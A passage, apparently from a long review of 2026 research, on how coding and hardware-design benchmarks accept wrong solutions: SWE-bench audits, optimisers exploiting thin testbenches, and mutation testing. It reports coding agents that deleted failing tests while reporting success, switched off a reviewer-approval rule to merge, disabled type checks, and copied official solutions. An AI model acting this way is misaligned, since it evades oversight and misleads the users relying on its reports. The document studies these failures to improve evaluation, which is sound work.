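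In this audit, a patch counts as wrong if it fails a new test that the official fix passes. Such a test can reject a correct patch if it requires some incidental detail of the official fix. Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found this fault in 53 tasks and rewrote the faulty tests. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2 per cent of the total. Two of the researchers also classified the errors in 100 rejected patches and found that 47 had wrong logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

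In one of their examples, a task asked for a change in how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches did not, and they fail if the password is a number. The original test used only a text password. Deciding whether the new test is fair still takes judgement, because it depends on whether Django should accept a numeric password. The official fix suggests that it should but does not prove it.

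### When a different answer is a wrong one

Running a patch beside the official fix can show that they behave differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. An earlier audit, PatchDiff, confirmed that only 28.6 per cent of the differing patches it reviewed were incorrect, and could not judge most of them either way. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, recommend recording the observed difference separately from the verdict and keeping the uncertain cases. They decline to combine the published error rates into one figure, because each rate depends on its own set of patches and its own rule for judging them.

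Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, tried to automate the judgement of whether a passing patch is correct. An agent running GPT-5.5 lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the official solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent, told not to infer requirements from the official solution, then decides whether the task asks for the tested behaviour.

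They applied this to 4,487 passing submissions by recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks, and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4 per cent). DeepSWE, the largest, has 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, with their own tests, to avoid the weak tests of earlier benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
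| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplies four-fifths of the refutations, and without it the overall rate is 18.6 per cent. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

Some refuted submissions are plainly wrong. In one DeepSWE task, the official tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than another one. A patch passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it impossible to decompress. Others fail on unusual inputs. One task was to support assigning values to a list in reverse order, and the official tests always took the values from a separate list. A patch copied the values one at a time, so reversing a list into itself turned [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 1].

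The results depend heavily on the second agent's decision about whether a failure is a real violation. To save money, Yao and colleagues also tried reusing each new test on every other passing submission for the same task, without repeating that check. On three benchmarks this refuted 63.6 per cent of passing submissions, but only 49.2 per cent of those refutations matched the individual audits. They attribute the mismatch mainly to ambiguous task descriptions, where a test may enforce one of several readings.

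Rajan, whose audit of training data appeared earlier, examined 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models. He found that 542 of them, or 40 per cent, gave a different answer from the official solution on a requirement stated in the task. Two language models, working separately, both classified 47 of the 542 as wrong. A stricter model review of the 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. The 12 confirmed cases are 0.9 per cent of all the patches, compared with the 43.5 per cent reported by Yao and colleagues.

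The two studies used different models and submissions, and Rajan describes his count as a lower bound. Even so, his share of differing patches is close to the other study's share of refuted ones. The gap between 0.9 and 43.5 per cent may therefore come less from the patches' behaviour than from how strictly each study counted differences as errors. Both studies used language models to make that judgement, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many DeepSWE passes are wrong.

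### Tests that reject correct solutions

In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4 per cent of these tasks had such tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of weaknesses in graders, wrongly describes this as a finding about tests that accept incorrect solutions.

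OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, and faulty tests are one reason models struggle, so the 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are at least 16.4 per cent of the 500, because this audit did not cover the other 362. An agent can still pass a faulty task by guessing the detail that the test requires or by remembering the original fix from its training data. An agent that did neither could score at most 83.6 per cent if the tests for all 82 tasks rejected every other solution.

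SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, has similar faults. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark. After a first round of revisions, one language model compared every task's instructions with its tests and official fix, and another examined why four agent set-ups had failed. Together they flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags and rejected those on 45 tasks.

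When the engineers revised a task's instructions, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix wrote a solution from the new text. The engineers kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together made up 66 per cent of the benchmark.

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading set-up | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
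| Tests require something the instructions omit | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Wrong solutions pass |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

One task required agents to use the folder's name when an application had no name of its own. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the official fix removes the `.app` ending, a step that was not in the instructions.

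The 66 per cent figure overstates how many tasks gave wrong grades. For 223 of the tasks it counts, the only change specific to the task was to the grading files, such as a script that ran all of a project's tests when it needed only a few. The other 257 are 35 per cent of the benchmark, which is closer to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams may have defined a broken task differently.

The table also understates the number of weak tests, because the second model examined failed runs, where the tests might have rejected a correct solution, but nobody examined passing runs for wrong solutions in the same way. Dan and colleagues chose not to write new tests, so they discarded nearly all the tasks where they found weak tests. In one of these tasks, the tests for a new cache covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

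Rajan tested 100 of the repaired tasks by asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that passed without solving the problem. It succeeded on 23, and in each case the patch failed an extra test that the official fix passes. One task called for a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, and the patch blocked only the two arguments in the tests. These results show that the tests can accept wrong patches, but not how often agents submit them. The success rate also depends on which model writes the patches. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the official fix for 22.4 per cent of tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8 per cent.

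### Correct patches that agents copied

Like the Qwen Team's model in training, agents on SWE-bench Pro can look up finished solutions, because the benchmark uses public projects. Dan and colleagues write that one frontier model copied the official solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The copied patches may have been good, but the other 114 passes were not evidence of whether the model could write the solutions itself.

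SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair project, closed the same leak by blocking sites that host code. It also hid files related to the tests and revised 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures once the leaks were closed, while 15 failures became passes. Some of the 186 original patches may have been correct, because an agent that loses access to a correct answer can fail a task it had passed.

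Wang and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found that some of the grading software relies on results that the agent can influence.

### How far a measurement can move

These corrections can change a headline score a great deal. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 51.4 per cent of its attempts at the original SWE-bench Pro tasks, while Dan and colleagues report 95.5 per cent for the same model on their repaired version. Dan and colleagues also gave the model more time to reason and used different agent software, so the repairs explain only part of the difference. Still, a buyer's impression of the model would depend heavily on which score they saw.

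The same problem affects a measure that people use to forecast AI progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if successful runs that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Running more tasks would not settle which rule to use.

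### Transcripts of real use

An agent working on a benchmark task only has to satisfy a grader, but in ordinary work it also reports to a person, who may read only its summary. Transluce, which makes software for analysing AI agents, studied how often agents mislead that person or weaken checks on their own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) covers about 8,600 real coding sessions. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

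The team measured two behaviours, "overselling" and "monitor evasion". An agent oversells when its messages give the user a better impression of the work than the evidence in the session supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a test, a review or another check without the user's permission. The team counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

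Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric. The team had tried earlier versions of the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set of sessions labelled by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether it should stand. The team designed these checks mainly to prevent false accusations, so they would do less to find severe cases the judge had missed.

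| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own use | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of about 2 per cent for each behaviour therefore describes SWE-chat alone, and pooling both sources gives about 1 per cent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also reports that one user's sessions account for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. That user may have had unusually detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Some sessions have no checks to evade, so the rate among sessions with checks must be higher than 1.9 per cent, by an unknown amount. The team also warns against comparing models, because people used them for different work.

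In one session, the user asked the agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its closing message, where it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick and listed 16 converted tests in that file. The equivalent for the saturating adder would be to delete the only test with a sum above 255 and report that the testbench was up to date.

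Another agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its changes into a project's main branch. It switched off the requirement, merged the changes and switched the requirement back on, telling the user only that the automatic checks had passed and it was merging. In a third session, an agent turned off type checking in a project's test files because this was quicker than fixing the errors. Agents often claimed that a test they skipped concerned unrelated code or an existing bug, but they seldom checked. The team could not determine whether most of these claims were true.

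### Wrong code that nobody noticed

A transcript shows what an agent did and what it told the user, but often not whether the code works. If an agent shortened the saturating adder and truthfully reported that every test passed, Transluce's judge would be right to clear the session. The rubric for overselling excludes accurate reports of success, and an agent that does not change the tests has not evaded a monitor.

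The rubric also excludes honest mistakes from the severe cases, which makes sense in a study of misconduct. The 2 per cent rate, like the rates from *CheatBench*, therefore does not measure how often agents deliver wrong code.

Users' complaints are an incomplete record of errors because users can complain only about errors they notice. The Transluce team found these complaints hard to interpret, because some sessions ended early and some users took their complaints back. The team had only the transcripts, not each project's full code, so it often could not tell how much a skipped test mattered. It also found omissions harder to detect than actions, because proving that an agent never did something means checking the whole session.

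Benchmark auditors can find silent errors because every task comes with an official solution that they can run beside the patch. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature usually has no such solution. Researchers also cannot assume that benchmark error rates apply to real sessions, since the procedure of Yao and colleagues gave rates from 7.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the benchmark. They could trace later bug fixes back to lines that an agent wrote, but this would miss every fault that nobody has found.

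## Optimising hardware code for size, speed and power under a testbench

The shortened adder was an invented example, but several recent systems optimise circuits under the same conditions. Each gives a language model a working design, asks for a smaller, faster or lower-power one, and accepts a candidate only if it passes a testbench. Much of the logic in a circuit handles cases that seldom occur, such as an overflow, a full buffer, or a reset in the middle of an operation, and a testbench is likely to miss those cases. The usual measure is the product of area, delay and power, so a deletion that lowers each by 10 per cent cuts the product by 27 per cent.

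### A search of 3,200 attempts

Zhou and colleagues call their system TTT-RTL, for test-time training. It starts afresh on each circuit and updates the model's weights as it searches. The model is Qwen3-8B, which has open weights and 8 billion parameters. In the team's main case study, a run has 100 rounds. In each round, the system picks four earlier designs from a pool and has the model write eight new versions of each, so a run makes 3,200 attempts.

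The prompt contains the original circuit with its measured cost, the specification, and the chosen earlier design with its cost and test result. It ends with an instruction to produce a design with a lower cost than the earlier one.

Each attempt then goes through three stages and stops at the first failure. A compiler checks the syntax, and code that does not compile earns a fraction of 0.1 that shrinks with the number of errors. A simulator runs the testbench, and a single mismatch leaves the attempt with 0.1. Finally, a synthesis tool called Yosys turns the design into gates, and the system calculates its cost. A design that gets this far earns the full reward described earlier:

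0.1 + 1.0 + 10 × (reference cost / candidate cost)

A design that passes the tests earns a reward of 11.1 if its cost matches the reference's, 21.1 if its cost is half the reference's and 41.1 if it is a quarter. If the testbench misses a failure, the reward for exploiting that gap has no upper limit.

The training rule favours the cheapest design in a group more strongly than GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, which gave the correct adder and the shortened one the same advantage in the earlier group of eight. TTT-RTL gives attempt i a weight w_i = exp(β × reward) and computes its advantage as

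A_i = w_i / (mean weight of the other attempts in the group) − 1

The system sets β separately for each group so that the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed amount (in the standard setting, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln 2). If the correct adder matches the reference's cost and the broken, shortened one costs a third less, the broken adder gets +7.6, the correct one +1.1 and each of the six failing designs −0.7. The update would then push the model towards the broken adder more than six times as hard as towards the correct one.

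The pool can spread the fault further. The system ranks each stored design by the best reward among its direct descendants, plus a bonus for designs it has seldom tried, and builds on the highest-ranked ones. Later attempts would therefore often start from a broken design with a high reward. Developers can't just drop the pool, because the search depends on it. In single runs on the case-study circuit, removing the pool reduced the saving from 45.3 to 13.3 per cent. With neither the pool nor any training, 3,200 attempts by the same model produced no working design.

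### A leading-zero unit from a real processor

For the case study, Zhou and colleagues used a leading-zero anticipator from the XuanTie C910, an open-source processor core whose RTL they describe as well tuned by hand. When a processor subtracts two nearly equal floating-point numbers, the result begins with a run of zeros, and the processor must shift the result left to remove them. A leading-zero anticipator saves time by working out the length of that run from the operands while the subtraction is still in progress. The C910's anticipator takes two 24-bit operands and one bit that marks a subtraction, for a total of 49 input bits.

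The unit's first stage turns the operands into a 24-bit string. Its second stage, a priority encoder, outputs the position of the first 1 in that string, from 0 to 23, or 24 if there is no 1. The original encoder compares the string with 24 patterns in order of priority, and synthesis turns these comparisons into a long chain of logic that limits the unit's speed.

The search left the first stage unchanged and rewrote the second. The new encoder divides the string into six groups of four bits, finds the first group that contains a 1, and then finds the first 1 within that group. If the string begins 0000 0010, the first 1 comes after four zeros in the first group and two in the second, so the answer is 4 + 2 = 6. The delay fell from 2,191 to 1,315 picoseconds and the area from 1,553 to 1,051 square micrometres. The product of the two, which the search was minimising, fell by 59.4 per cent.

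That figure comes from the best run. The best rewards in repeated runs during development ranged from 15.6 to 25.7, or savings of about 31 to 59 per cent. In a later comparison, four runs with the same method averaged 21.96, a saving of about 52 per cent.

### Whether the new unit still counts correctly

A reader can see why the new design should work. Both versions have the same first stage, so the two units agree on every input if their encoders agree on every 24-bit string. Grouping the bits cannot change the answer, because the first 1 in the string always lies in the first group that contains a 1.

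The testbench runs the original and the candidate side by side on about 1,050 inputs, including some that suit this circuit, and rejects the candidate after any mismatch. Some tests move a single 1 through all 24 positions of an operand, and a hundred subtract numbers that differ in only one bit, the case engineers built the unit to handle. Another 800 inputs are random, but these seldom produce a long run of zeros. If each bit of the string is 1 at least a third of the time, independently of the others, at most about six of the 800 reach the lower half of the encoder.

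With 49 input bits, the unit has 2^49 possible inputs, or about 563 trillion. By the formula for random tests, a unit that passes 800 of them could still be wrong on up to about 0.37 per cent of inputs, or two trillion. That limit does not strictly apply here, because the random inputs came from a fixed seed and the search had 3,200 attempts at passing the same tests.

Zhou and colleagues write that the testbench makes their result a "functional-equivalence claim" against the original unit. In the paper's limitations, they say they checked correctness only by simulation and call a formal equivalence check the natural next step.

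In the published code, the new encoder reuses a small cell from the C910 to tell whether a group contains a 1. It leaves the cell's output unconnected and instead reads the signal by its path name inside the cell. Simulators follow such names, but synthesis tools vary in how they treat them. If Yosys had not made the connection, the measured area and delay would belong to a different circuit from the one that passed the tests. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the team reports no simulation of the synthesised gates that would rule it out.

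The new unit is probably correct, though the readable code is better evidence for this than the 1,050 tests. Exhaustive testing could have made this certain for the encoder, which has only 2^24 (16.8 million) possible inputs. A simulator that tried 100,000 a second would finish in under three minutes.

### Savings that need an explanation

Zhou and colleagues also ran their system on RTLLM, a benchmark of small circuits that each come with a human-written reference and testbench. It produced a passing design for 48 of 49 circuits. On the 44 that all the compared systems completed, it reduced the product of area, delay and power by a geometric mean of 65.1 per cent. Three earlier systems that search with a fixed model achieved smaller reductions: REvolution 26.1 per cent, VeriAgent 18.7 and EvolVE 12.8. Those figures came from published runs with a different model, GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison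 does not isolate the effect of the training.

Some of the savings are hard to believe. The product of area, power and delay for the optimised 8-bit adder is 1.4 per cent of the reference's. Even if area and power had both halved, the delay would have had to fall from 0.34 nanoseconds to about 0.02. That is roughly the delay of a single gate, but the carry in an adder has to pass through several. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their timing tool reported zero delay on a few circuits, which they do not name. They say this affects all the systems equally, but the other three all produced an 8-bit adder whose product was 15 per cent higher than the reference's.

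An adder at 1.4 per cent of the reference cost earns about 715 points under the reward formula, while one that matches the reference cost earns 11.1. An error in measuring cost can therefore mislead the search as badly as a gap in the testbench. Six of the 44 circuits ended below a tenth of their reference cost. Leaving them out lowers the average saving from 65 to about 51 per cent.

*PRISM* shows how a developer can unintentionally ask for unsafe deletions. It prompts a model with 15 rewriting strategies. One is to narrow the datapath when this is "provably safe under TB behavior", where TB is the testbench. Another is to remove unreachable branches "while preserving TB outputs". Under the thin testbench, a model that followed these instructions literally would delete the ninth bit of the saturating adder's sum and the saturating branch.

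*PRISM* reports average savings on RTLLM of 24 per cent in area, 25 per cent in power and 21 per cent in delay. Some individual savings are much larger. The area of a fixed-point adder fell by 93 per cent. That of a fixed-point subtractor fell by 96 per cent, which left it about half the size of the benchmark's original 8-bit adder. TTT-RTL also reports a 94 per cent saving on the fixed-point adder. The original fixed-point adder may have been very wasteful, or both systems may have found the same gap in the tests.

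*PRISM* also reduced the area of a Johnson counter to exactly a quarter, from 340.48 to 85.12 square micrometres. A Johnson counter is a chain of registers. At each clock tick, every register passes its bit to the next, and the first register receives the inverse of the last one's bit. After a reset to all zeros, ones therefore fill the chain from the front, one register per tick. If a testbench ran for at most a quarter as many ticks as there are registers, the last three-quarters of the registers would stay at 0, and a design without them would pass.

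This would account for a saving of exactly a quarter, but *PRISM* does not explain the saving, and other explanations are possible. A chain of n registers goes through only 2n states, so a more compact circuit could in principle produce the same outputs. None of the four systems that Zhou and colleagues compared, including their own, saved anything on this counter.

Any broken designs that pass the tests could also affect how *PRISM* chooses candidates. Full synthesis is slow, so a second model predicts which candidates are worth synthesising in full. *PRISM* trained that model on about 10,000 modules and their rewritten variants to prefer the variants that saved more, and checked the variants only by rerunning each module's testbench. If some variants saved area by dropping untested behaviour, the model learned to rank such rewrites highly.

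A large saving does not by itself show that an optimised circuit has lost logic it needs. In *POET*, Ping, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised 40 circuits from RTL-OPT, a benchmark that supplies two versions of each design. They started from the version that used more power, so there was known waste to remove. The area of one circuit, a saturating adder, fell by 46 per cent, from 78.47 to 42.29 square micrometres, with no change in delay, and the smaller adder passed an equivalence check. When they simply asked a model to optimise the same adder, it returned a faulty one.

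### What each system checks

Ping and colleagues reduce the risk of a bad testbench by dividing the work between a language model and a simulator. The model reads the original circuit, describes what it does, and chooses inputs that cover normal and boundary cases. The simulator then runs the original circuit on those inputs and records the outputs as the expected answers. This means the model doesn't have to work out the correct outputs, which language models do unreliably when a circuit has registers, but it can still overlook an important input.

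Ping and colleagues' formal definition wrongly treats any design that passes this testbench as equivalent to the original, but in their evaluation they also ran an equivalence check on the final designs. All 40 of their system's designs were correct, compared with 36 for REvolution, which in this experiment used testbenches written entirely by a language model. Asking the model directly for an optimised circuit gave 29 correct designs, and asking it to reason step by step gave 33. When Ping and colleagues replaced their own testbenches with ones that a model wrote unaided, their system's correct designs fell from 40 to 35.

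In the evaluation, the circuit optimiser ended with a wrong design four or five times in 40 when its tests were weak. The results are less informative about how the better testbenches perform under heavier optimisation, because the system ran for at most 10 generations of 10 candidates per circuit, compared with 3,200 attempts in the C910 search.

*ARES* is stricter because it runs its equivalence check on candidates during the search, not only on the final designs. It also synthesises each candidate and simulates the resulting gates on its 10,000 random inputs, which would expose faults such as a signal that synthesis left unconnected.

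| System | Inputs tried on each candidate | Formal equivalence check |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-RTL (Zhou and colleagues), C910 unit | About 1,050, some chosen for this circuit | None |
| *PRISM* | Those in the circuit's testbench | None described |
| REvolution, as run by Ping and colleagues | Chosen by a model, which also supplies the expected outputs | On final designs only: 36 of 40 correct |
| POET (Ping and colleagues) | Chosen by a model, with expected outputs from the original circuit | On final designs only: 40 of 40 correct |
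| *ARES* | 10,000 random | On every candidate, with one exception |

On three circuits not seen during development, *ARES* reduced the product of area, power and delay by between 18 and 34 per cent, depending on the circuit and the model, compared with 65 per cent for TTT-RTL. The gap could come from deletions in TTT-RTL that a formal check would have blocked. It could also arise because *ARES* worked on larger circuits and used a commercial synthesis tool, which makes many simplifications on its own that don't count towards the model's savings. None of these teams ran the same optimiser on the same circuits with and without a formal check, so nobody knows how much of the reported savings such a check would remove.

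The exception in the table is a multiply-accumulate unit, a circuit that multiplies numbers and adds up the results. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted it, and *ARES* optimised the draft. Instead of checking equivalence, the team tested each candidate on 100,000 random blocks of data per number format and required every output to be within 0.1 per cent of a high-precision result. The cost fell by 72 per cent, from 174.8 to an average of 49.3, and reached 22.3 in the best run. A published design that engineers optimised by hand has a cost of 36.9.

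Much of this saving probably came from removing waste in the draft. However, a tolerance also lets an optimiser trade accuracy for area up to the limit, and a random sample can miss rare inputs where the error exceeds that limit.

### Keeping the final check apart from the search

A test run can end without a verdict because the simulator crashes or runs out of time, so a grader needs a rule for missing results. A design could also cause this by containing `$finish`, the Verilog command that ends a simulation. The simulation could then end before the testbench had compared anything, and a grader that looked only for error messages would find none. Synthesis tools generally ignore `$finish`, so it would not make the circuit larger.

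Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe rules that deal with this in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, where an AI agent trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write RTL and GPU programs. The human team required the grader to record each attempt as a pass, a fail or unjudged, to have positive evidence for every pass, and to keep computing faults separate from wrong answers. An exploit detector also decided whether an attempt was eligible for its normal reward. The agent could choose how the training treated unjudged attempts, but it could not weaken the standard of correctness. Zhou and colleagues also require positive evidence for the C910 unit. Their system accepts a design only if all the comparisons run and none fails.

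These rules prevent accidental and fraudulent passes, but they do not help if the design has adapted to the tests. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, raise this problem about their own results. Their team at NVIDIA built a GPT-5.3 agent that writes and repairs hardware code. It solved 47.8 per cent of the tasks in twelve sets after the first round and eventually all of them, counting a task whose tests contradict its specification. On one set, where the agent must complete unfinished RTL, the rate rose from 3.2 to 100 per cent over 82 rounds.

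After each round, the agent could read the simulator's messages and a record of what had failed, and the same tests decided the final score. Yu and colleagues warn that a pass may therefore mean only that a design "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces". An agent that has seen which input failed can add a special case for it instead of fixing the general fault. Yu and colleagues add that existing benchmarks for hardware agents generally cannot detect this.

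They propose that benchmarks separate the feedback an agent uses for repairs from the tests that set its final score. The agent would still see detailed failures while it works, as a human engineer does. The final score would come from checks that the agent never sees, such as new random tests, an independent reference model, or a formal equivalence check. SWE-bench already hides its final tests from agents, but the audits of that benchmark showed that hidden tests can also be too weak.

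If an optimiser's winning design fails a hidden check at the end, the other leading designs may have the same fault, and the developer may have to repeat much of the search. Running the hidden tests earlier would make them part of the selection, so they would no longer be an independent check. A developer can run a formal equivalence check on every candidate and show the model each counterexample without this problem, because the check leaves no untested behaviour for the search to drop. The main obstacle is the time each check takes.

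## How many faults hardware testbenches miss

An optimiser can delete necessary logic and still pass only where the testbench fails to check that logic. TTT-RTL and *PRISM* both took circuits and testbenches from RTLLM, so the evidence for their savings depends partly on how thorough those testbenches are. Bhadra measured their thoroughness by mutation testing with his own tool, GateTruth.

### Planting faults in RTLLM

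GateTruth searches the text of a reference design for every place where one of its fault types fits. It can shift the boundary of a comparison, swap an operator, invert a condition or an output, reverse a shift, flip the meaning of a reset signal, or delete an assignment, such as the saturating adder's `y = 255`. The commonest fault makes a register keep its old value:

```verilog
count <= count + 1;   // original
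count <= count;       // faulty copy
```

These faults made up 367 of the 775 mutants in the RTLLM audit, and they resemble changes that an optimiser benefits from making. If a register has no other update, it never changes after reset in the faulty design, so a synthesis tool can remove it and the logic that fed it. A testbench that misses the fault would also accept the smaller circuit.

Before planting faults, GateTruth runs each unmodified reference design through its own testbench, because rejecting a faulty version shows nothing if the testbench also rejects the original. Four of RTLLM's 50 designs failed this check. Two use language features that the open-source simulator, Icarus Verilog, does not support. A third has a testbench that reads the clock at the instant the design changes it, so the result depends on which the simulator does first. The fourth, a divider called `radix2_div`,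 gave wrong answers, such as 6400 in hexadecimal for 123 ÷ 123, where the testbench expected 0001. Bhadra ran it on only one simulator.

GateTruth runs the mutants one at a time. On a busy machine, a slow simulation can hit its time limit, and a tool that treats every timeout as a kill would then overstate how many mutants the testbench catches. When a mutant times out, GateTruth retries it with a longer limit and counts it as missed if it still does not finish.

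| Kill rate | Designs |
|---|---|
| 0–24% | 6 |
| 25–49% | 5 |
| 50–74% | 12 |
| 75–94% | 10 |
| 95–99% | 0 |
| 100% | 13 |

The median design had a kill rate of 74.0 per cent. The testbenches killed 440 of the 775 mutants overall, or 56.8 per cent. This pooled figure is lower because designs with many mutants weigh more in it, and one design alone had 115.

Bhadra requires his own testbenches to kill at least 95 per cent of mutants, and 33 of the 46 RTLLM testbenches (72 per cent) fall below that threshold. The threshold is strict because many designs have few mutants. Half have ten or fewer, and any design with fewer than 20 falls below 95 per cent if a single mutant survives. No design scored between 95 and 100 per cent, so the 33 are all the testbenches that left at least one mutant unkilled. One of them, for an 8-bit multiplier, is included only because two mutants timed out.

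Some of the other 32 may have missed only equivalent mutants, which GateTruth does not remove. That explanation is much less plausible for the eleven designs below 50 per cent, because more than half of their mutants would have to be equivalent.

The rates also depend on the mix of faults. RTLLM's testbenches missed 80 per cent of the inverted bitwise operations but only 12 per cent of one class of inverted outputs, and they caught all four faults in reset signals. Planting more of the last two kinds of fault would have lowered the pooled miss rate for the same testbenches.

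The audit has results for only one outside benchmark, RTLLM. Bhadra left VerilogEval for later. He also tried CVDP, a set of 783 hardware problems from NVIDIA, but found no usable reference design in the 302 problems he inspected. NVIDIA withholds the solutions to keep models from training on them, so outsiders have no reference designs to plant faults in.

### Why larger designs did worse

In the audit, the low scores come from larger designs, not from tiny ones, where a single missed fault lowers the score a lot.

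| Designs, by number of mutants | Mutants in each | Median kill rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 with the fewest | 1 to 7 | 100% |
| 15 in the middle | 7 to 13 | 75.0% |
| 16 with the most | 15 to 115 | 61.4% |

Luck does not explain this. If every mutant had the same 57 per cent chance of being killed, a design with four mutants would reach a 100 per cent kill rate about one time in ten, but at least eight of the 15 smallest designs did. The link between size and kill rate is moderate, with a rank correlation of −0.39, and Bhadra did not test what causes it.

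Testbenches probably miss more faults in large designs because those faults are harder to reach and harder to see. For example, a queue that holds sixteen items must refuse a seventeenth. Its overflow logic does nothing until the queue is full, so a test that writes only ten items can't detect a fault there. Even when a test reaches a fault, the wrong value may sit in an internal register for many clock cycles before it affects an output, and the simulation may end first. A testbench therefore has to grow with the design to catch the same share of faults, and whoever writes it has to think of each long sequence of inputs needed to expose them.

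Two other explanations could contribute. Larger designs may contain more redundant code, and so more equivalent mutants. They may also have a different mix of fault types, which differ widely in how often they survive. The number of mutants is only a proxy for design size, since it counts the places where GateTruth's faults can be inserted.

For an optimiser the pattern is unwelcome whatever its cause. Large designs have the most logic to remove.

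### GateTruth's own testbenches

The audit is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. GateTruth includes 60 design tasks with testbenches, which AI coding assistants largely drafted and Bhadra reviewed. He first reported that all 60 testbenches cleared the floor, but only 46 did.

The count fell in two steps. The mutant generator excluded from the score a handwritten list of 72 faults that Bhadra had reasoned were equivalent to the original. When he ran them, the testbenches killed 36, which proves that those 36 were not equivalent. Nobody has settled whether the other 36 are equivalent. Removing the list brought the count down to 49.

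An outside reviewer then noticed that the tool also credited the testbench with mutants that did not compile and mutants that only a formal check had caught. One task removed for this reason was a saturating accumulator, a circuit that keeps a running total and stops at its maximum. Simulation caught 14 of its 15 mutants, and a formal property caught the last. The reviewer also found that if the hidden tests were missing, every mutant failed and the tool reported a perfect score.

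Bhadra had also revised ten testbenches to raise them above the minimum kill rate, but seven still fall short. Part of the revision was adding the surviving mutants to the list of supposed equivalents. Before the revision, the ten had a median kill rate of 77.5 per cent, close to RTLLM's 74.0. This is weak evidence about testbenches in general, because Bhadra chose these ten for revision because they scored badly.

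Comparing GateTruth's 46 of 60 with RTLLM's 13 of 46 is therefore unfair. The RTLLM team never saw this measure, while GateTruth's testbenches came from a project that knew about the 95 per cent floor. Of the 50 GateTruth testbenches that nobody revised for their kill rates, 43 clear the floor. This suggests that a known target helps, though the designs also differ.

The errors in GateTruth's certification made testbenches look better than they were, so they give no reason to think the RTLLM figures are too harsh. One mistake in the RTLLM audit did make testbenches look worse. An earlier version used a compiler setting that rejected two valid designs, and both scored above the median once Bhadra corrected it. The share of designs below the floor barely changed, from 32 of 44 to 33 of 46.

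The RTLLM audit still counts as kills 13 mutants that failed to compile, contrary to GateTruth's own rule. Excluding them would lower the pooled kill rate from 56.8 to 56.0 per cent. Re-running a random sample of nine designs gave identical results, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that the faults are well chosen.

### The same circuits in an optimiser's results

For each RTLLM circuit, Zhou and colleagues report the product of area, delay and power for the design optimised by TTT-RTL, as a ratio to the same product for the reference design. Neither they nor Bhadra compares kill rates with these ratios.

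The testbenches for three designs in the audit had a kill rate of zero, meaning they caught none of the injected faults. TTT-RTL reported very large savings on all three designs, and an even larger saving on the divider whose reference design fails its own testbench.

| Circuit | Mutants killed | TTT-RTL's cost ratio | Best ratio among the three other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| `adder_8bit` | 0 of 1 | 0.014 | 1.152 |
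| `edge_detect` | 0 of 10 | 0.086 | 0.904 |
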